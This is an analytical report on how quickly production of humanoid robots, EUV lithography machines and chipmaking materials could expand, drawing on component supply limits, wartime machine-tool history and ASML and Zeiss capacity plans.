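The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the output of 2025. Existing factories could make enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, for 1.25 million humanoids a year. They could make enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would limit production only at much higher volumes. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories make each year.

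These ceilings assume that humanoids get every reducer in the world, but industrial arms need them too. If three of a typical arm's six joints used cycloidal reducers, 570,000 arms would take 1.7 million of the 2 million made each year, leaving enough for only 75,000 humanoids. Smaller arms use other types, so there would probably be enough for more humanoids than that, but humanoid makers might have to outbid arm makers well before they reached 500,000 a year.

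Better hands would also reduce the number of robots that existing factories could produce. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand, and designs like this could triple the number of reducers in a robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's output of those gears would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Fingers also need much smaller gears than other joints, so existing production lines may not be able to make them. Robots with simple grippers would avoid this problem, if they can do the work.

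Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need cleanrooms. Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting lower margins than the Japanese companies that used to dominate. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand jumped suddenly, they think 10 to 30 times today's output is plausible by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

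Magnet supply is more a political risk than a physical limit. The motors in robot joints usually contain magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes around nine-tenths of the world's neodymium magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for magnets containing certain heavier rare earths. If each humanoid used 3 kilograms of magnets, making 10 million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth of current world production. Chinese robot makers could probably get that much, but their foreign competitors might not. The US could also raise trade barriers. A US investigation on which CSET submitted comments covers imports of robots and industrial machinery, including computer-controlled machine tools.

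### Three years after a jump in demand

New factories take time to build even when money is plentiful. In China, builders usually finish one in 10 to 12 months and can do it in 6 to 9. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant can be much quicker. Ford switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones in 8 to 10 months.

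Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed to make humanoids from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 a year. They assume it reaches 60% of that, so making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 people, no more than the average combined workforce on four or five large fab construction sites.

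Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and ask how many humanoids factories could be making three years later. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of fast production. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

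In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) is far more optimistic. He thinks the world could make a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, mainly car plants. His estimate compares how much material car plants and robot plants process. It's reasonable by weight, because a car weighs about 20 times as much as a humanoid. But a billion humanoids of Denain and Rivière's design would need 22 billion reducers a year, about 1,300 times current output. Car plants make a lot of gears for transmissions, and some of those lines might switch to planetary reducers, although a robot joint needs less play between its gears than a car transmission does.

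A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, however, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. One reason given is that Waymo has working self-driving taxis but still needs years to build up its fleet. But Waymo also needs regulators' approval to run cars on public roads, and a robot in a closed factory wouldn't need that approval.

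Higher output should make robots cheaper. Todd puts the current cost of a humanoid at about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles. The cost would then reach the $30,000 in Binder's main calculation after five or six doublings, at about 400,000 robots a year. That output is just below the reducer ceiling, so Binder's price doesn't require production in the tens of millions.

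### What wartime production shows

Denain and Rivière also looked at cases where governments suddenly needed far more of something and compared how fast yearly output grew before and after each shock.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
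| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases and multiply the current growth rate of robot output by it. This shortens the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. The 16-month figure is too low for arms, for which a factor of 1.4 gives about 20 months. Humanoid output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, more than the 5 to 10 million they consider plausible after looking at factories and components.

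The lower figure is more trustworthy, because multiplying an earlier growth rate makes the answer depend heavily on that rate. For humanoids, that rate is the least reliable number in the study. Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, but that is also a guess.

The wartime figures show that factories could double their output of complicated machines every 5 to 13 months without AI. This doesn't establish that any particular robot part would scale as well, and wartime governments had powers that a robot company lacks. For example, American carmakers made their last passenger cars in February 1942, according to American Machinist's *1940s*. Their plants and workers then switched to making weapons.

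The United States also started with a lot of slack. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, argues that US war production was no miracle, given the country's raw materials, skilled workforce, good transport and distance from enemy bombers. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. He thinks better organisation could have raised output sooner, since the government set up its first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 but its last agency to supervise it only in May 1943. AI managers might avoid some of that delay, but they wouldn't have a similar pool of idle workers to hire unless office jobs had disappeared by then.

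### The machines that cut the gears

Reducer makers need machine tools to cut and grind gear teeth, and makers of screws and bearings need grinders too. World output of machine tools is worth very roughly $80 billion a year. *Machine Tools* (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg, 2021) lists China, Germany and Japan as the most important producers, followed by Italy, South Korea, the United States and Taiwan. China uses most of the machines it makes, while the other large producers export many of theirs. A robot maker outside China would therefore depend heavily on a few exporting countries.

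During the Korean War, TIME's *The Key to Rearmament* explained that the machine-tool industry "must make its own tools" before it could start supplying anyone else. This takes a small share of the industry's output. HyperWar Foundation's *Estimated Total Requirements of Machine Tools, 1942–45* reproduces a British planning table in which the makers of machine tools and small tools needed 11,000 of the 111,148 machines required in 1942, or about 10%. Their share fell to 4% in 1943 and 1.5% in 1944. Binder estimates that doubling machine-tool capacity in the modern US economy would take 29 days' worth of output, or about 8% of a year's production.

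The clearest example of how quickly the machine tool industry can grow in practice is the United States between 1939 and 1943. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) gives shipments before and during the war, and two wartime TIME articles, *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* and *Tooling up for 44-54?*, cover the years between.

| Period | US machine-tool shipments per year | Source |
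|---|---|---|
| 1929–1938, average | $100 million | Ristuccia and Tooze |
| 1939 | $200 million | TIME |
| 1940 | $450 million | TIME |
| 1941 | $775–840 million | TIME and TIME |
| April 1942 to June 1943 | $1.2 billion | Ristuccia and Tooze |

Yearly shipments doubled about every 15 months from 1939, though growth slowed each year. Over the first two years the workforce grew 2.6-fold, from 43,000 to 110,000, while deliveries rose about fourfold. So the industry grew partly by hiring and partly by producing more per worker, though higher prices may explain some of the gap between growth in deliveries and growth in the workforce.

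Most of the higher estimates of the expansion start from a worse year or period. Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) puts wartime output at more than ten times the prewar average, but that average includes the Depression. Shipments fell by 87% between 1929 and 1932, according to FRED's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States*. Rosenblatt (2018), writing for an advocacy site, counts machines and gets a ninefold rise, from 34,000 in 1938 to 307,000 in 1942. Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) reports a War Production Board claim that production was fifteen times the 1939 level, but this is hard to reconcile with the dollar figures, which give a factor of six or seven.

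The stock of machine tools grew much more slowly than the production of new ones. Ristuccia and Tooze report that metalworking factories had 896,000 machine tools at the start of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, an increase of 69% in five years. At that rate the stock would take more than six years to double. Output per machine rose by 131% between 1939 and 1944, but factories that already ran day and night could not repeat most of that gain.

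Buyers could, however, concentrate on the machines they needed most. The number of gear-cutting machines rose from about 21,000 to 55,000 over the same five years, and the number of production grinders from 57,000 to 159,000. Both doubled in about three and a half years. Factories had 94,000 production grinders in 1930, so more than a third of the increase only replaced those lost during the 1930s, whereas the number of gear-cutting machines had not fallen in that decade.

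Making the 220 million reducers for 10 million humanoids in a year would take about 37,000 gear-cutting and grinding machines, if each reducer needed one hour of machine time (an invented figure) and each machine ran for 6,000 hours a year. The United States alone added almost 37,000 gear-cutting machines between 1940 and 1945, plus 102,000 grinders. Modern precision grinders are harder to build, but factories around the world would share the work.

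Waits for machine tools could still delay the first robot factories. Early in the war boom, TIME reported that many makers were warning buyers of waits of a year or more, which were due partly to the makers' fear of expanding too much. TIME also reported that in early 1941 the government restricted deliveries to keep machines from going to civilian industries. By December 1942 the industry had nine months of unfilled orders, even though it had expanded. A machine also had to be installed in a factory before it could produce anything, and the weapons in use in 1942 came from plants whose owners had ordered their machine tools in late 1940.

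The makers' fear of overcapacity was justified. They built about 800,000 machine tools during the war and then had to compete with 300,000 surplus ones, which the government sold at 15 cents on the dollar. Production slumped for five years. When the Korean War began, the industry could not repeat its earlier performance. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business heard from an Alabama firm that faced a wait of at least 15 months for a surface grinder. A Texas firm ordered a lathe in September 1950 and, after five postponements, was promised delivery in June 1952. The industry consisted of about 300 companies, most with 200 to 250 workers, and it waited more than a year for substantial government help.

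Guaranteed payment was a large part of why machine-tool makers expanded so quickly in the 1940s. According to Rosenblatt, a government corporation financed 35 new machine-tool plants, equipped 131 others, paid makers 30% in advance and pooled orders so that no maker would be left with unsold machines. AI companies or governments could offer similar terms today. Without them, small makers of gear grinders might respond to a robot boom by quoting longer delivery times instead of expanding, because they would bear most of the loss if the boom ended.

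### Robots that make robots

Denain and Rivière mostly exclude the effect of robots building robots from their estimates, because it would start to matter only once many capable robots were already working. They expect robots to help assemble more robots, build factories faster and produce training data, which would shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production.

Final assembly of robots is probably the least valuable place to start using robot labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, which is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot if each person works 2,000 hours a year. RoboFab's planned staff of 500 would spend about 170 hours per robot if it makes 6,000 a year, though larger plants should need less. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work 20 hours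 a day. A robot working at a third of human speed would therefore do about 2,400 hours of human work a year, enough to assemble at least 14 robots at RoboFab's rate or about 100 at 24 hours each. At these rates, the need for assembly labour would hardly slow the growth of the robot population. Robot labour would help more in making gears, motors and machine tools, and in building the factories that produce them.

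Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has for decades used its own robots to make parts for new ones, and some of its lines run unattended for long periods. But people plan and maintain the lines, and outside suppliers provide many of the materials and components, so the production is automated but has low closure.

Much of the later growth might not need humanoids. *Toward deep automation* argues that the crucial step is to automate the design and construction of production machines, many of which repeat a single motion. Designing these machines and making their components is expensive today. If AI made design cheap, a reducer factory might use thousands of simple fixed machines and only a few robots with hands. Its expansion would then depend more on the supply of machine tools than on the supply of humanoids.

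### How many robots a fab programme would need

Robot output matters for chips only if a fab programme would use a large part of it. CSET's earlier count of 635 fabs between 1990 and 2020 averages about 20 a year, so a programme of 20 large fabs a year would match the historical rate, and 100 a year would be five times that rate. Each large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build.

Making a fab's chip tools, which cost about $15 billion, also takes labour. If each worker in the toolmakers' entire supply chain accounts for $200,000 of that a year, the tools represent 75,000 person-years. If half of that work is manual, robots would have to do 37,500 person-years, about twice as much as on the building site. The $200,000 figure and the manual share are both rough guesses. The table uses Epoch AI's range of speeds and 20-hour working day.

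| Fabs started per year | Work that robots do | Robots needed at a third of human speed | Robots needed at a tenth of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Construction | 250,000–330,000 | 0.8–1.1 million |
| 20 | Construction and making the chip tools | about 0.9 million | about 3 million |
| 100 | Construction | 1.2–1.6 million | 4–5.5 million |
| 100 | Construction and making the chip tools | 4.3–4.7 million | 14–16 million |

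These figures are for robots in use at one time, and the same robots could move from fab to fab until they wore out. If the robots worked at a third of human speed, today's supply of reducers would be enough to make the construction robots for 20 fabs a year in less than a year, provided that fab builders could outbid all other buyers. By the end of 2030, factories making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year could produce, in about a year, the robots needed to build 100 fabs a year.

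The supply of robots would become a serious limit only if the programme were very large and the robots very slow. The most demanding case in the table would need 14 to 16 million robots, which is one and a half to three years of that output. Raising their speed from a tenth to a third of a person's would reduce the number by 70%, and better software might achieve this without any extra reducers. People could also do part of the work while the robot factories expanded. A shortage of robots might delay the change from human crews to robot crews by a few years, but it probably wouldn't stop chipmakers from building more fabs in the meantime.

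## How fast the makers of lithography and other chip tools can expand

Many companies can make gears and motors for robots, but only ASML makes EUV machines, and it buys all their mirrors from one supplier. Its output is still rising quickly. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Whether Coleman or Binder is right about chips depends largely on how long ASML can sustain this growth.

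### ASML's plans

Engineers call the standard machines low-NA. NA, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. A wider cone prints finer lines:

**finest line ≈ k × wavelength / NA**

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.32, a low-NA machine (NA 0.33) prints lines about 13 nanometres wide, and ASML's newer High-NA machine (NA 0.55) prints lines about 8 nanometres wide. ASML expects to sell only four or five High-NA machines in 2026, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Statementdog's transcript of ASML's July earnings call.

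ASML (2026) plans to increase its low-NA capacity by 30% in 2027, from 65 machines a year to about 85, and is studying a further 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. It has the same plans for immersion machines, which print coarser layers using deep ultraviolet light and a film of water. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts immersion capacity at 130 machines in 2026, 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028.

In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the results interview *ASML Holding NV* (2026) that the two planned increases of 30% would not meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. Some chipmakers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML has not announced a higher target.

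### From yearly output to machines in use

At 30% growth a year, ASML's output doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). The number of machines in use, which limits how many wafers fabs can print, grows more slowly.

About 300 EUV machines were in use at the end of 2025, judging by ASML's yearly sales since 2018. Dylan Patel's forecast of 700 machines in 2030 implies a similar figure. If output rose evenly from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030, ASML would make about 425 in those five years, so about 275 of the 700 would already have been in use at the end of 2025.

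Newer machines are also faster. ASML's *Strategic report* lists the current model at 230 wafers an hour and the previous one at 160. A model that can print 260 is due in small numbers in 2027. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the machines shipped in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, although there would be only 30% more of them. If the 2027 machines run at 230 wafers an hour, the 2026 machines must average about 206.

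| Year | Low-NA machines made | EUV machines in use at year end | Growth in machines | Combined speed, wafers per hour | Growth in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 300 | – | 48,000 | – |
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% | 61,000 | 28% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% | 81,000 | 32% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% | 108,000 | 33% |

*Assumes that machines in use at the end of 2025 average 160 wafers an hour, that 2028 machines average 245, and that fabs scrap none. Leaves out new High-NA machines.*

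If output kept growing by 30% a year, the number of machines in use would double in 3.3 years, by early 2029, and their combined speed would double in about 2.6 years.

These speeds count each pass through a machine, and a wafer needs one pass for every EUV layer. Fouquet said that new generations of memory chips use more of these layers. If the average wafer needed a fifth more passes by 2028, output of finished wafers would grow only as fast as the number of machines, at 22–24% a year. That is still well above the 16.8–18.2% that Coleman expects even with very capable AI. The growth would be delayed, because chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Fabs also need cleanrooms to put the machines in.

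Upgrading existing machines adds capacity faster than building new ones. Dassen said in ASML's July results video (ASML, 2026) that many upgrades consist mainly of software and take up little machine time. As a hypothetical example, an upgrade that raised 100 older machines from 160 to 200 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as 17 new machines and require no new mirrors.

### The mirrors

The production capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, ASML's only supplier of optics, limits how many machines ASML can make, according to ASML's annual report as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Only Zeiss builds these optics, at two sites in Germany, Oberkochen and Wetzlar.

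EUV machines need mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light. Even a good EUV mirror, coated with dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflects about 70% of it. After eleven reflections, about 2% of the light is left (0.7¹¹), so the mirrors must scatter very little of it. After polishing each mirror, Zeiss repeatedly measures it and removes material where the surface is too high, until the shape is correct to within a fraction of a nanometre. This takes months for the largest mirrors, which are used in High-NA machines. Zeiss measures these mirrors in a vacuum chamber 5 metres by 10 that has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons.

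Tom's Hardware points out that extra floor space doesn't shorten any of these steps. But it lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once, which raises output just as well. A simple rule connects the two:

**items in progress = items finished per year × years per item**

If each mirror took six months to make (an invented figure), Zeiss would need about 600 in progress at any time to supply eleven mirrors for each of 110 machines a year. To double output, it could either work on 1,200 at once or finish each mirror in three months. The first option would require more polishing machines, measuring chambers and trained opticians, but no new technique.

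Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of production and related space at Oberkochen. It broke ground in 2022, staff moved into the first building in July 2026, and the other buildings will follow in stages. At that pace of about four years, a building started in late 2026 would open in late 2030. Faster construction is physically possible, since Taiwanese builders finish whole fabs in less than half that time.

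A lack of money doesn't seem to be limiting expansion either. By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion and paid it another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. ASML's loans for new plant carry no interest, and the repayments vary with Zeiss's revenue, so ASML bears part of the risk of a slump.

Zeiss will have to grow faster than it has recently. ASML wants to make 30% more low-NA and immersion machines in 2027, but its purchases from Zeiss rose by 19% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Mirrors for High-NA machines will also take up some of the new space, since they weigh about ten times as much as those in low-NA machines. Samsung plans to use High-NA machines in mass production from 2028 and TSMC from about 2030.

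### Lasers, stages and vacuum

The German company Trumpf makes the laser that produces the EUV light by turning about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into glowing plasma. The laser has hundreds of thousands of parts, so assembly, alignment and testing probably take most of the time needed to build it. heise online names Trumpf and Zeiss as suppliers on which ASML's growth depends. Trumpf should find it easier to expand than Zeiss, because it has long experience of making industrial lasers and its work doesn't involve months of polishing. Brighter light can also make up for some missing machines, because each wafer then needs less time. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, the most powerful so far.

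The wafer sits on a magnetically levitated stage that must position it to within about a nanometre. Every stage has its own tiny errors, which engineers measure and program the machine to correct. They do the same for the sensors that track the stage and map the wafer's height. Much of the time it takes to build a machine goes into this calibration, which needs skill but few scarce materials.

Air absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. The large vacuum chambers need accurate machining, and they need careful cleaning because traces of oil or water would damage the mirrors. Pumping the air out takes time that software can't eliminate. The pumps and valves are more ordinary, and other toolmakers buy similar ones, so a boom in etching tools could make ASML wait longer for its supply.

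ASML's suppliers make most of the parts and modules in its machines, so a shortage could start at any of many firms. For most parts, though, ASML could try to find a second supplier.

### Assembly and testing

Not long ago, ASML needed about 22 weeks to assemble and test an EUV machine in its cleanrooms. Dassen told reporters it was now aiming for 15 to 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Each machine takes up a cabin, a separate part of the cleanroom, while ASML builds it.

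The rule for mirrors also applies to the cabins where ASML builds its machines. At 22 weeks each, 65 machines a year would occupy about 28 cabins. At 15.5 weeks, the same cabins could produce more than 90 machines a year, enough for the whole increase planned for 2027. Making 110 a year at that pace would take about 33 cabins. ASML is also moving prototypes and research machines out of its cabins, which could free the five extra cabins needed. This explains how Fouquet can promise two increases of 30% without building a new cleanroom.

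Part of the time saved comes from shorter tests. Dassen said ASML saw ways to test less without losing quality, and that customers were open to the idea. In the last boom, ASML similarly shipped some machines before finishing the factory tests, and completed the tests at customers' fabs. So some of the 22 weeks went to factory testing that ASML could have cut or moved to customers' fabs.

Longer testing before delivery made sense when demand was weaker, since a fault costs more to repair in a customer's fab than at ASML. In a shortage, shorter tests can be better because fabs get machines sooner. If shorter tests save five weeks per machine, but one machine in ten then needs six more weeks of repairs after delivery, the average loss is 0.6 weeks per machine, much less than the gain. This works only while serious faults remain rare, and a fab that has to stop a whole production line would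 lose far more than six weeks of one machine's output.

### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

Several companies make etching and deposition tools, including Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. A typical tool has several similar chambers around a robot that passes wafers between them. These chambers are much easier to copy than EUV optics. If one maker can't deliver, a fab can sometimes buy from another, but it has to test the new tool on wafers first.

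The wait for these tools has nevertheless doubled, which can happen even while output grows. If makers' yearly output rises 20% while the wait doubles, their unfilled orders grow 2.4-fold. The shortage of radio-frequency power supplies is a narrower problem, which toolmakers could ease by helping other electronics firms to make them. In early 2026, more tools would not always have helped, because cleanroom space was also short.

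Inspection and measuring tools, of which the American company KLA is the largest maker, contain precise optics and detectors. One new tool can replace several older ones. ASML's latest tool for measuring how well layers line up is 60% faster than its predecessor, and one of its inspection tools, which uses 25 electron beams, is ten times as fast as a single-beam tool. But chipmakers also measure more with each new generation of chips, which offsets some of the gain.

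Other tools can partly replace EUV machines. Before EUV, chipmakers printed fine patterns by multi-patterning, which splits a pattern among several immersion exposures with extra etching and deposition in between. Memory makers have been moving from multi-patterning to single EUV exposures because they cost less, but chipmakers could use more multi-patterning again on some layers if EUV machines were scarce enough. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that chipmakers in China, where ASML is not allowed to sell EUV machines, already make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines. Multi-patterning would only ease an EUV shortage, because it takes more steps and more tools per wafer, and immersion machines also need Zeiss optics.

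### What AI and robots could shorten

AI could probably save the most time in calibration, testing and polishing. A system trained on data from every earlier machine might find the cause of a fault in minutes, or predict from one measurement how a mirror would respond to the next correction. If Zeiss then needed half as many rounds of polishing and measuring per mirror, its existing equipment could finish almost twice as many mirrors.

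Robots would be harder to introduce here than in reducer factories, which repeat the same movements millions of times. At 110 machines a year, a part that appears once in each machine needs fitting only about twice a week, so a robot would get little practice and a company would save little by automating the job. Technicians working under AI direction would probably help sooner, since ASML and Zeiss could train more of them and run more shifts. Robots could take over simpler work first, such as cleaning parts and moving them between stations, and could help put up new buildings.

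Physics sets a minimum time for some steps. Coatings grow at a limited speed, vacuum chambers give off gas for days, and optics have to settle at a steady temperature before anyone can measure them accurately. Some faults appear only after a machine has run for weeks. Like the other fixed times in chipmaking, these delay the first extra machine but don't limit how many ASML and Zeiss can build at once.

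The skills of opticians and installation engineers are a more serious obstacle, because companies can't copy them the way they copy a polishing machine. ASML needs more people to install each additional machine, and Fouquet said the company was expanding its teams. If AI can't learn these skills from recordings and data, training people could take longer than constructing the buildings.

### How much of the slowness was caution

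ASML could have grown faster if it had expected more orders. At the peak of the pandemic boom, its capacity covered only about half of demand (van Gerven 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). In November 2022 it told investors that it would raise capacity to 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. Then orders weakened, and it made 44 low-NA machines in 2025 and about 65 in 2026. If it had made 90 in each year, fabs would have about 70 more machines at the end of 2026, an increase of almost a fifth.

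In October 2025, ASML (2025) promised only that its 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025. A year later it expected them to rise by about 36%. Cautious forecasting also led to a shortage of immersion machines. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers ended up ordering, so deliveries were low in the first half of 2026.

Chipmakers have been careful too, since an expensive fab can stand half empty after a boom. Van Gerven says they may therefore be expanding more slowly than their customers want. Morningstar thinks ASML became confident enough to expand once customers made down payments on their orders. American machine-tool makers also expanded faster in the 1940s once a government corporation paid them in advance.

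The same history makes ASML's present growth weaker evidence of how fast it can grow after 2028. Much of the increase to 85 machines uses capacity that ASML and its suppliers had prepared for a boom that didn't last. Dassen acknowledged that they were drawing on earlier investments in the items with the longest lead times. Growth of 30% a year in 2029 and 2030 would need more such investments, and if Zeiss needs more space than it is now building, that work would have to start soon. Before ASML's October statement, Morningstar expected ASML's sales growth to fall below 10% a year in 2029 and 2030.

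ASML's plans fall far short of Coleman's test of making more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. But if ASML kept increasing its output by 30% a year, it would make more than 200 machines in 2031, and the number in use would grow by about a quarter each year until then. His forecast of less than 20% would then be wrong even without robots or much better AI.

Growth as fast as in Binder's model would require a much larger change. To double the number of EUV machines in use during 2029, ASML would have to make 560 that year, five times as many as it hopes to make in 2028. If each machine occupied a cabin for 15.5 weeks, ASML would need about 170 cabins. If AI and robots instead allowed ASML and its suppliers to double their output every year from 2029, the number of machines in use would first double after about 21 months, and again 16 months later.

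## Chemicals, wafers, gases and packaging materials

A shortage of materials would limit chip production even if fabs had more lithography machines. A fab consumes blank wafers, acids, solvents, polishing liquids and many gases, and each chip then needs a package, the layered base that connects it to a circuit board. Few of these materials can replace one another, so a $20 billion plant with every tool in place could stand idle for lack of a gas or liquid that makes up a tiny part of its costs.

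### Purity and approval

Making chemicals pure enough for chipmaking is usually harder than making enough of them. Chipmakers limit the metal in their purest chemicals to a few parts per trillion, or a few millionths of a gram per tonne. A dirty valve or drum can add more than that, so a company that makes ordinary hydrogen peroxide can't supply a fab just by fitting a better filter.

Chipmakers also test each new material before they buy it in volume, a process called qualification. They analyse samples, run test wafers and compare the yields of several batches. Then they check that the finished chips last, for example by running them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Qualification typically takes several months to two years. A supplier usually has to repeat part of it even when it only moves an approved product to a new line.

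This caution is justified. In early 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats a wafer before lithography, ruined so many wafers at TSMC that the company's revenue for the quarter fell by about $550 million.

### Six materials and their makers

Five companies make most of the world's 300-millimetre wafers. They melt very pure silicon, pull a single crystal from the melt, saw it into discs and polish them. One of the five, GlobalWafers, broke ground on a plant in Sherman, Texas, in December 2022 and opened it in May 2025.

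The silicon melts in a crucible of high-purity quartz, because ordinary quartz would contaminate it. Most of that quartz comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Photoresist comes mainly from Japan. Its makers adjust each recipe to a particular chipmaker's process, so a fab that changes its resist has to readjust its exposure and etching steps.

Two of the scarcest materials, low-expansion glass cloth and build-up film, go into the package substrate beneath a high-end chip. The substrate is a small board whose wiring spreads the chip's tiny contacts out to the wider spacing of a circuit board. Its core contains the glass cloth, which hardly expands when heated, and thin layers of the film insulate the wiring on either side of the core. Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* explains that AI chips need larger substrates with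 more layers, and therefore more film. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes almost all build-up film.

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during processing, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Helium is a by-product of natural gas production, so a higher helium price alone rarely leads anyone to open a new gas field.

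| Material | Main makers or sources | Share of supply | Time to add capacity | Time to approve a new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Over 80% together | 2–3 years | Up to a year |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About 90% from Japan | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | Most quartz for crucibles | 2 years or more | About a year |
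| Build-up film | Ajinomoto | Over 95% | About 4 years for the next plant | A year or more |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo | About 90% | 14 months at an existing site | About 7 months for Nittobo's new line, probably longer for rivals |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | Qatar about a third | About 5 years to restore Qatar's lost capacity | Weeks to months |

*The times for wafers, photoresist and quartz, and the approval times for film and helium, are rough estimates.*

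Production of some less well-known materials is just as slow to expand. Fuso Chemical makes the ultra-pure silica particles that go into polishing liquids. According to Japan IR's summary of the company's announcement, it plans to spend ¥40 billion (about $250 million) on new facilities that will open in February 2029 and add only about 20% to its capacity at first.

### Glass cloth, from raw material to approved package

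When a chip heats up, its package expands, and if the package expands more than the silicon, it bends and can break connections. How much the package expands depends partly on the glass cloth inside it. Over a width of 100 millimetres and a temperature rise of 70°C, silicon grows by about 18 micrometres, ordinary E-glass by about 39, and T-glass, a low-expansion glass made by the Japanese company Nittobo, by about 20.

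Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* describes how Nittobo makes glass cloth. The company melts silica-rich raw materials in electric furnaces at 1,600–1,700°C, spins the glass into yarn and weaves it into very thin cloth. Another company soaks the cloth in resin and adds copper foil to make a laminate. A substrate maker adds the film and wiring, and a packaging company attaches the chip. A flaw in the yarn might appear only at the last stage, so approving a new cloth can involve four or five companies.

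| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | Demand for T-glass passes Nittobo's capacity |
| 7 August 2025 | The Japanese government approves Nittobo's plan to triple capacity for the most advanced chips |
| October 2025 | Work on the new line in Fukushima begins |
| November 2025 | Nittobo hires the Taiwanese company Nan Ya Plastics to weave some of its special glass |
| December 2026 | Nittobo is due to finish the Fukushima line |
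| July 2027 | Supply from the expansion is due to begin |

The construction dates and the Nan Ya contract come from Nittobo's annual report, *有価証券報告書* (2026). The approval and the supply date come from *供給確保計画の概要* (2025), a summary by Japan's industry ministry, METI. The starting point comes from the market researcher Prismark, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*. The Nittobo and METI documents give different costs, ¥15 billion and ¥7.2 billion, probably because the government plan covers only part of the project.

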